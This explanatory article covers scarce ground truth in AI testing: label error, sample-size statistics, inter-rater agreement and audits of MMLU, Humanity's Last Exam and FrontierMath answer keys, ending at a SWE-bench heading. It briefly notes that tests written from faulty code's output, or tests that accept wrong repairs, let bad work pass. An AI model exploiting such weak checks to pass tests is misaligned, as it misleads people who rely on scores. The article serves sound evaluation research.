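# Ground truth scarcity in testing AI systems and the limits of human labelling

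## What a test of an AI system needs: reference answers and people to write them

In AI testing, ground truth is the correct answer or verdict for a test case, as far as anyone can establish it. Developers, buyers and regulators test a system by giving it tasks and counting how often its output is right, which is meaningful only if someone has determined the right output for each task. People do most of this work, by writing answers, writing programs that check answers, or judging the outputs themselves. AI systems now produce text, code and mathematics much faster than qualified people can do this work, so ground truth has become scarce relative to the output that needs it.

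HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* reproduces one in full, which asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Suppose a tester runs a model's function on the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 with a threshold of 0.3, and it returns False. The tester can tell this is an error because the people who wrote the problem recorded True as the expected output (3.9 and 4.0 are only 0.1 apart). The problem comes with seven such pairs of input and expected output, and the code must get all seven right. The model's score is the share of the 164 problems it solves. Without the expected outputs, the tester could still run the model's programs but couldn't score them.

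The recorded True is a reference answer, the answer a test scores an output against. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and its reference answers form its answer key. A label is a judgement someone attaches to a single item, such as "correct", "harmful" or a score from 1 to 5. An annotator is a person who writes labels or reference answers. Software engineers use a broader term, "test oracle", for any procedure that decides whether a system's output on a given input is correct.

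Writers on AI often say "ground truth" when they mean the recorded answer. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, gives "reference", "gold" and "ground truth" as names for the desired output stored with each input. The distinction between the truth and the recorded answer matters when the recorded answer is wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished. One listener labelled 197 clips to check the dataset's labels, and three of the listener's own labels were wrong. All seven of the project's labellers had contradicted them in the same direction, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

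### Four ways to reach a verdict

The easiest way to score an AI system's output is to match it against an answer key. This works when a question has one right answer and one way to write it, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or a whole number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used language models as graders. The sample ends in 2024, so the share using model graders is probably higher today.

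Running checks suits tasks with many right solutions. Two programmers will solve the HumanEval exercise with different code, and both solutions can pass the seven test cases. But someone still has to supply the expected outputs, which is the hard part. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, write complete test cases from problem descriptions, and then sorted the faulty ones by hand. On HumanEval, 88.89% of the faulty cases had a wrong expected output and 11.11% had a bad input. On six other benchmarks, wrong expected outputs made up about 80% of the faults or more. These percentages cover only the faulty tests, so they don't give an overall error rate, and stronger models will make fewer such mistakes.

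A model that sees the code under test can also write down whatever the code returns as the expected result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes how a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so rating tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover rewards the mistake.

Where there is no answer key and no checks exist, a person has to read the output. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject gibberish, but to validate a coherent summary, the reader may first have to read the book, then check facts and draw on knowledge of the field. The alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades an AI system's outputs in seconds, but human labels are still needed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from a network of nine countries and the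 European Union, tells evaluators to validate a judge's scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating grading leads evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

How far to trust a test's verdict depends largely on where the expected answer came from, not just on the method. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function called isLeapYear, run on the year 1900. A test may state that the result should be false. That line of code looks the same whether it rests on the calendar rule (a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if 400 also divides it), the existing program's output, a second program, or a language model's memory. The paper distinguishes seven such sources of authority. In just over half of the 83 studies it reviewed, the oracle used no specification,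 meaning no explicit description of the intended behaviour that a sceptic could inspect. The paper's ordering of the sources is a conceptual argument, with no measured error rates behind it. The question of what would justify a verdict also applies to a printed answer key, which depends on a person who worked the problem out or copied the answer from someone who did.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty decades before language models. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes an oracle as a mechanism that predicts the expected outcome for a test input and then compares the program's actual output with the prediction. The comparison is usually trivial, but the prediction may be infeasible. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) uses the name "test oracle problem" for the resulting challenge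 of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. It notes that a human has to decide whether the behaviour is correct when there is no automated oracle.

In a classic 1982 account, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, or if an oracle exists in theory but is too difficult to apply in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people write them to find an answer that nobody has yet. Patel and Hierons give machine learning algorithms as an example, since their purpose is to discover new knowledge. Other programs are non-testable because they produce so much output that nobody can check all of it.

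Language models fit both descriptions. People ask them questions they can't answer themselves, and the models write more than anyone reads. A further complication is that these systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas an engineer who writes a sorting routine can say in advance what it should do with any list. In machine learning the data serve as the oracle, according to Seca's *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), and they do not always represent the problem correctly. One of Seca's examples is a picture of a bucket full of oranges, where either "bucket" or "oranges" is a defensible label for the most salient object. Whichever label is chosen, the test will mark the other wrong. Seca adds that companies usually buy such labels from outside firms, which can be expensive.

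Reference answers are harder to provide for open-ended text than for classification. A classifier picks from a short list of categories, so one label per item is enough to score it. A request for an essay or a treatment plan has so many acceptable responses that, as Huyen argues, nobody could compile a complete list to compare against. Testers can partly work around missing reference answers with methods such as metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs for related inputs are related in the way they should be. These methods can expose faults, but a system that passes them may still be wrong.

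### How many verdicts a score needs

A benchmark score is an estimate. The questions are a sample from all the questions the tester might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the value an unlimited supply of questions would give, is

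√(p(1 − p)/n).

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a measured score covers the underlying value about 95% of the time. For a model that solves 90% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 85% to 95%.

Comparing two models takes more questions, because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 91%. The variances per question are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0900 and 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819, which add up to 0.1719. For the gap of 0.01 to reach 1.96 standard errors, each model has to answer at least 0.1719 × 1.96² / 0.01², or about 6,600, questions.

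Suppose five annotators each spend ten minutes on every item, which is a short time for a difficult one. The hours in the table are for one set of items.

| Scores of the two models | Items needed per model | Annotator hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 210 | 175 |
| 90% and 93% | 660 | 550 |
| 90% and 92% | 1,570 | 1,300 |
| 90% and 91% | 6,600 | 5,500 |

5,500 hours is about three years of full-time work for one person. Annotators writing an answer key do this work once, and the key can be reused for every later model. If they are grading free-form outputs instead, they have to do the work separately for each model, which takes 11,000 hours for both, and repeat it when the next model comes out.

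Two corrections change the estimate of 6,600 questions, one lowering it and the other raising it. When both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question, which removes much of the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. If the models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the test needs about 3,300 questions. But 6,600 questions are only enough to make an *observed* gap of one point statistically significant. A test of that size would miss a real gap of one point about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many questions. With both corrections, the test needs roughly 6,800.

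Related questions also measure a model less precisely than the same number of independent ones. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error in Miller's data, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Better analysis can recover some of the precision. The US standards institute NIST used data from 22 frontier models to show that a more elaborate regression model in many cases quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and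 found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Miller advises that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions, but the worked example behind this advice aims to detect a gap of three points. Leading models often differ by less than that, which takes more questions to detect, and rare failures require even larger samples.

All these formulas take each verdict as given, so they measure sampling error but can't detect faults in the items themselves. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a gap between languages that was entirely due to faulty items. The study paired faithful answers about a text with deliberately false ones and measured how often model judges picked the faithful answer. One judge did so in about 64% of Turkish cases, against 96% of English ones. The gap persisted when the Turkish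 sample grew from 50 items to 500 (95% interval 60% to 68%), and again when a different model wrote the false answers in a controlled experiment. It also had a plausible explanation in how the models process Turkish. But a setting meant for the judges' one-token replies had cut off one model's false Turkish answers after five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the judge had been comparing faithful answers with fragments. Ballı found this by reading the raw items, and recommends that researchers read fifteen to twenty from each condition before they compute anything.

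### What wrong reference answers do to a score

Suppose a share e of the reference answers in a benchmark is wrong, and that the errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. A model whose true accuracy is a will earn credit for its right answers only where the key is right. It will also earn some credit by accident, where its own answer happens to coincide with a wrong key. Writing m for the probability of such a match on an item with a wrong key,

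measured score = a(1 − e) + e·m.

If a fraction e = 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 72%, plus any wrong answers that happen to match the errors in the key. On four-option questions, these matches add about 0.7 points, because the model errs on 20% of the miskeyed items and one in three of those errors matches the key. A perfect solver never gives a wrong answer, so it gets no accidental matches and scores 1 − e, or 90%.

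Errors in the answer key make the best models hard to tell apart. The loss of eight or ten points would matter little if every model lost the same amount, since their ranking would stay the same. But a model with a true accuracy of 99% makes a third as many mistakes as one with 97%, which is a large improvement for many uses. With 10% of the keys wrong, they score about 89.1% and 87.3%, and look almost alike. The better model appears to fail 10.9% of items, but 9.9 points of that are false rejections, meaning right answers that the test marks wrong. A developer who studies this model's failures to fix them will spend about nine-tenths of the time on faults in the answer key.

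For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed frontier models' results on six physics benchmarks. They found errors in the materials of all six, and these errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. Faulty grading was the larger problem on two of the benchmarks. The published scores had substantially understated what the models could do.

How much a given label error rate matters therefore depends on how good the models are. The labels in *TamilEOT* are about 97.1% accurate, by an estimate that rests on the 197 clips mentioned above. The best model agrees with them 86.13% of the time, about eleven points lower, so label quality is not yet limiting the score. A score of 99% from a later model would be a warning sign, because a score well above 97.1% means the model agrees with some of the labellers' mistakes. This can happen if the model saw the answer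 key in training or makes the same errors as the people who wrote it. In the formula, m is then no longer small, and false acceptances (wrong outputs that the test passes) raise the score.

Errors in reference answers can also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many wrong labels to older benchmarks, whose mistakes later ones copied unchanged, sometimes into many generated variants of one question. Since 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reuse existing benchmark data, one annotator's mistake can affect several scores that look independent. The same audit also found items with no stable best answer, which a more careful answer key cannot fix because the right option depends on the convention one follows.

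### Measuring whether annotators agree

Testers can seldom compare a label with the ground truth, since the label is there to stand in for it. What they can do is ask two or more annotators to label the same items and see how often they give the same answer. This is inter-rater agreement. The raw percentage flatters the annotators, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide, and will do so very often if nearly every item belongs in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label:

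κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 outputs:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: incorrect** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 outputs. But each of them says "correct" 90% of the time, so chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which outputs are incorrect. At least one annotator marked 15 outputs incorrect, but both marked only 5 of those incorrect. If they had agreed equally often on a balanced set, with both calling 45 outputs correct and 45 incorrect, kappa would be 0.80.

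Different corrections for chance agreement give different values of kappa. Bean and colleagues had two experts code the same 46 papers and reported a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This version assumes that random choices would be spread evenly over the available categories. For the table above, it gives 0.80, while Cohen's kappa gives 0.44, so a kappa value is hard to interpret without the variant and the table. The result from Bean and colleagues still shows that specialists with a shared codebook can disagree a good deal about papers in their own field.

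Agreement is evidence, sometimes good evidence, that a label is correct. In *TamilEOT*, labels on which two independent sources agreed were 99.3% accurate, compared with 93.5% for disputed labels. But every extra annotator takes up time that could have gone into labelling more items. The 5,500 hours in the earlier example are enough to label 6,600 items five times each, or 33,000 items once.

### Where verdicts run short

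Reference answers are scarce, especially for hard questions, which few people can answer and even fewer have time to write up. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, could no longer distinguish between the best models within a year, and Huyen lists several successors that have also had to be replaced.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. The same answer key can be used to grade many models, but a reviewer has to read each new essay, long proof or large code change. RAND, the US research organisation, says the evaluation of open-ended tasks is often bottlenecked by naive automatic metrics or costly human grading, and NAAIMES acknowledges that manual review is not always feasible at scale.

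More money would ease both of these shortages, but it would help less with errors that people do not notice. Huyen remarks that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can do so in doctoral-level mathematics. If a flawed proof reads well enough that both annotators in the table pass it, it becomes one of the 85 outputs they agree are correct, and their shared error raises kappa.

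## Wrong answers in expert-written exams: MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Exams are a cheap way to compare language models, provided the answer key is right. Auditors have rechecked the keys of MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and found more faults the harder the exam was, even though better-qualified people wrote the harder ones.

### MMLU: an answer key collected from the web

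MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available online sources. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the annotation procedure is so poorly documented that errors are difficult to trace. Some errors are copying mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the source gives B. Others are harder to explain, such as the suggestion in the virology questions that the American army should go to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

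For the first version of MMLU-Redux, 14 experts checked 3,000 MMLU questions by hand to see whether each question was clear and its recorded answer correct. They found an error of some kind in 57% of the virology questions they examined. The dataset later grew to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that 29 of the other 35 were also wrong and left six unresolved. All 63 resolved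 keys were therefore wrong, which means that at least 91% of the 69 flagged questions had a wrong key.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the two exceptions, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that matched neither the answer key nor the models' answer.

One of the faulty items asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. Gross domestic product is the sum

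GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose a household pays $1,000 for the system. Imports rise by $1,000, so net exports (X − M) fall by $1,000. But consumption rises by the same $1,000, and the two changes cancel. This is as it should be, since GDP measures what a country produces and nobody in the United States produced the system. The recorded answer was that net exports and GDP both fall, which is the result of subtracting the import and forgetting the purchase. All twelve models chose the option in which net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

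A first-year economics student could settle that question. Unanimous disagreement with the key is a reliable sign of such errors on MMLU, but it misses most of them. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these. On the other 51 (60%), at least one model gave the key's answer, so the error went unflagged.

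The expert review also missed errors. The 5,406 questions probably come from the 5,700 in MMLU-Redux, in which case the experts had reviewed all 63 of the wrong keys and passed 29 of them. The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of the total, the way biologists estimate a lake's fish population from the tagged fish in a second catch. The experts found 85 wrong keys, and 34 of those were also among the 63. If the searches were independent, the total would be 85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions, of which the two searches together found 114. The true total is probably higher, because the searches probably weren't independent: an error that is obvious to an expert is more likely to be obvious to a model too.

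### Humanity's Last Exam: prizes for questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be much harder than MMLU. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question was eligible only if the leading models of the time failed it. Experts then reviewed the questions that passed this test, but the organisers expected them to spend only a few minutes on each. In that time a reviewer can check whether a solution seems plausible, but can rarely rederive a research-level answer.

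FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tested its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the recorded answers looked wrong. It then checked the text-only questions in these subjects and found that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. The exam's creators later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Some of the difference is probably a matter of judgement, because a paper that contradicts an answer is good evidence against it but may itself be wrong or concern slightly different conditions.

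*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far and covers the whole exam. Outside experts first judged each question, its recorded answer and the written solution. The team also had several frontier models attempt each question eight times and compared the results with the answer key. Internal reviewers then examined all this evidence, and a question counted as verified only if they found no problem with the question or its answer. If a question was faulty but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections and an internal expert decided on the final version.

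Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The auditors revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain, either because the team lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them or because the experts could not agree.

Some of the 1,143 revised questions had faults only in the written solution, which don't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues don't directly count the questions with faults that do affect scores, but their results allow an estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions with a corrected problem or answer, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If the entire rise came from the corrected questions, they make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only exam. The figure is nearly the same for most of the other models. It falls between the 18% and 29% found in the earlier checks, but it covers all subjects and leaves out any faults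 that remain among the 689 uncertain questions.

One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next token, and the large target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to that token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the target accepts every token and the rate is 1. The recorded answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round slightly differently in the two passes. That can happen on real hardware, but it isn't a property of the algorithm. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the exam.

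The table has the accuracy of five models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, in per cent.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
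| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The order of the models on the whole exam stays the same, so HLE scores were not badly misleading for ranking them, but they were off by about ten points as a measure of what the models could do. Grok 4.1 gets 43% of the corrected questions right but only 29% of the whole exam, so the corrected questions seem easier than the rest. Some of them had probably looked hard only because the key was wrong. The gap may also arise because the rest of the exam still contains the uncertain questions, where wrong keys may be lowering the scores.

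Models taking HLE state how confident they are in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the corrected questions also fell, from 63 to 28. Before the corrections, the model had often been confident in answers that the key marked wrong.

These gains warrant some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors. The reviewers could also see models' answers when they revised the key. If they deferred to a model that was wrong, the new key would mark the wrong answer as correct.

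### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

HLE's admission rule explains much of its error rate. The rule keeps questions on which models' answers differ from the key, whether the model is wrong or the key is. It therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong key, while removing the sound questions that models can solve.

Suppose that a share e of the submitted questions has a wrong key, and that at least one of the screening models solves a share s of the sound ones. If every question with a wrong key gets through, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

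e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The results for contributors who get 5% of their answers wrong, which is a respectable rate for difficult questions, are as follows.

| Sound questions that at least one model solves | Wrong keys after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row, but as the models improve, a larger share of the questions that survive the filter have wrong answers. A benchmark designer who repeats the HLE procedure with stronger models will therefore need much more review per question to end up with the same error rate. The prizes didn't help either, because they went to questions that models failed, and a contributor saw the models fail whether the problem was really hard or the contributor's own answer was wrong.

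The same thing happens to an ordinary exam as models improve, because faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still miss. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. For the study, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys for 612 questions without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined every objection. The objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model had solved. This pattern fits the formula's prediction, but clinicians have yet to review the objections, which cover ambiguous and outdated answers as well as wrong ones.

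### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath had better-qualified authors and more careful review than the other two exams. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medallists, contributed to a set of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI funded the benchmark and owns the 300 questions it commissioned. The answers are large integers or other exact mathematical objects, so a script can check them and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

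Mathematicians other than the author reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity, and Epoch then had a random subsample reviewed again. The second reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues described as comparable to those of other major machine learning benchmarks. Epoch also offered bounties for finding errors. At the time, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

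There were early signs that this process was missing some errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the statement of Epoch's first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula. The post's author noticed this in five minutes, but the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake and added that models seemed to have interpreted the formula as intended.

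In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. An error in the grading program had denied credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, according to the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch also fixed a misprint in a public problem, to which several models had been answering 281718171540, the correct answer to the problem as printed.

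On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It published version 2 on 12 June. The changes listed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* add up as follows.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
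|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% is about eight times the rate the second reviewers reported in 2024. If the early problems were as faulty as the later ones, those reviewers caught roughly one error in eight. That is a poor result for expert mathematicians looking for errors, but the task was very hard. Epoch calls the errors "small but critical". One slip in a long calculation gives a different integer, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of working independently will easily repeat the slip. A model will also almost never match a wrong twelve-digit integer by chance, whereas it can match a wrong key on a four-option question by guessing.

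The faults also distorted what people concluded about the models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled all the runs Epoch had and found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. GPT-5 then made another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems and solved none. The article put the original estimate of faulty problems at 7%, mentioned known uncorrected errors in 2%, and allowed 10% to be safe. On that basis, about 20% of the problems were likely to be out of reach for the models of the day. But about 43% were faulty, and a correct solution can't match a wrong key, however many attempts a model makes. The 57% without errors need not be the same problems that models had solved, but many of the unsolved ones were probably broken.

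Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later set a record on version 1, scoring 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. If it was impossible to earn the point on a faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57% on Tiers 1–3, and a model that scored 50% would have solved 87% of the sound problems. The 87% is an upper limit, because a model can sometimes guess what a garbled problem was meant to ask. Even so, 50% may have been close to the maximum score.

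Version 2 raised all scores and left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. By then, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

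A score of 98% is also evidence that the new answer key is correct. A model can't guess a large integer by luck, so when its answer matches the recorded one, both are probably right. This argument is weaker if the model had seen the solutions, and OpenAI had access to them for 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. But Epoch found no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doubt remains about the answers that the auditors corrected with AI help, since a match there may partly be agreement between two models. Epoch's newer benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, avoids this problem by having a computer check formal proofs.

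### Whether models can correct their own exam

All three audits used models to look for errors, and their corrections raised models' scores on HLE and FrontierMath. One can fairly object that models are helping to correct the tests used to score them. If models all make the same mistake on a question, they will reject its correct answer, and an auditor who trusts them will replace that answer with the mistake. Later models will then gain points for repeating it.

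Different models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions, which leaves only chance matches, reduced this to 26–27%. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among three independent sources.

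However, that comparison counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the answer key. If the key is wrong and both models are right, they are counted as making the same error. The 64–74% therefore mixes shared mistakes with wrong keys, and the true overlap is probably lower. On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), all the models' usable answers were the same and differed from the key. Researchers who collected new human labels for MMStar had found similar error rates.

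Models can make the same mistakes because they share training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about texts, such as EU laws, that the publisher had later corrected. More than half of the answers matched neither version. All five models gave the corrected version on six questions and the original mistake on three. One of those three was about a safety test for plastics that touch food, which the first published text made optional and the correction made mandatory. All five models answered that it was optional, so a check that flags an answer key when models agree on a different answer would have flagged a correct key.

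The value of a unanimous vote depends on how difficult the exam is for the models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight candidate answers to each question on several medical tests. It measures how often all eight agree and, when they do, how often their answer differs from the key. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of all questions with a unanimous answer that differs from the key. The table shows this share beside the results for MMLU and MMStar.

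| Test | Answers compared | Questions with a unanimous answer against the key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12 | 1.3% |
| MedQA | 8 | 7.9% |
| MMStar | up to 3 | 8.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 8 | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 8 | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 8 | 23% |

The twelve models are strong and MMLU's questions are fairly easy, so the models rarely all choose the same wrong option. When they all agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the most likely explanation is that the reference answer is wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is written for specialists, 79% of the unanimous answers differ from the reference answer. Unless nearly a quarter of the exam's reference answers are wrong, many of these cases are mistakes by the models. Consensus is therefore least reliable for finding wrong reference answers on the hardest exams, which also have the most of them.

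Challenging a unanimous answer can help a little. *Unanimously Wrong* asked the unanimously answered questions again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. The majority moved to a different answer in 14.0–26.5% of the cases where the consensus had been wrong, and in only 3.3–5.5% of those where it had been right. Since most wrong answers also survived, this method can help decide which answers a reviewer checks first, but it can't replace the review.

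Agreement between two models is more informative when the answer is a large exact number such as 281718171540, because they would not both reach it by chance, as they might with a multiple-choice option. They can still have misread the problem in the same way.

When models fail a question, that is weaker evidence of a wrong answer key than when they agree on a different answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* has the results of 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions. None of the 71 chose the recorded answer, D, to a law question about a candidate for state office. The key may be wrong, or the question may be too hard for all of them. The table of right and wrong answers can't settle this, so someone who knows the law has to read the question.

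Such readers reject a fair number of suspected errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked by hand three disputed questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It found independent support for a labelling error in one, the only one on which all seven model runs had agreed on another answer. Another was ambiguous, and the last listed the same wrong option twice. The paper warns that the number of flagged questions is not an error rate. In the medical audit described above, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an alternative to the key for 94 of the questions that all of them had missed. The objection to the key stood in 59 of these, and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' in only 45. Copying the majority's answer into the key would have introduced new errors.

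Experts can also confirm errors with much less work when models choose which questions to check. If about 2.9% of Yue and Vance's 5,406 questions have wrong keys, an expert who checks 69 of them at random will find about two. The 69 that the models flagged contained at least 63. But an expert who checked only those would have missed the 51 known errors that the models did not flag, so an audit also needs a random sample of the unflagged questions.

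## Software tests as the reference answer: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

A bug in a program has many correct solutions, unlike a FrontierMath problem. SWE-bench and its successors, long a standard way for AI companies to report coding ability, therefore score a repair by running tests from the project where the bug occurred. This means nobody has to judge each output by hand. But the developers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, and auditors have since found some that reject correct repairs and some that accept wrong ones.

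### Borrowing ground truth from a finished repair

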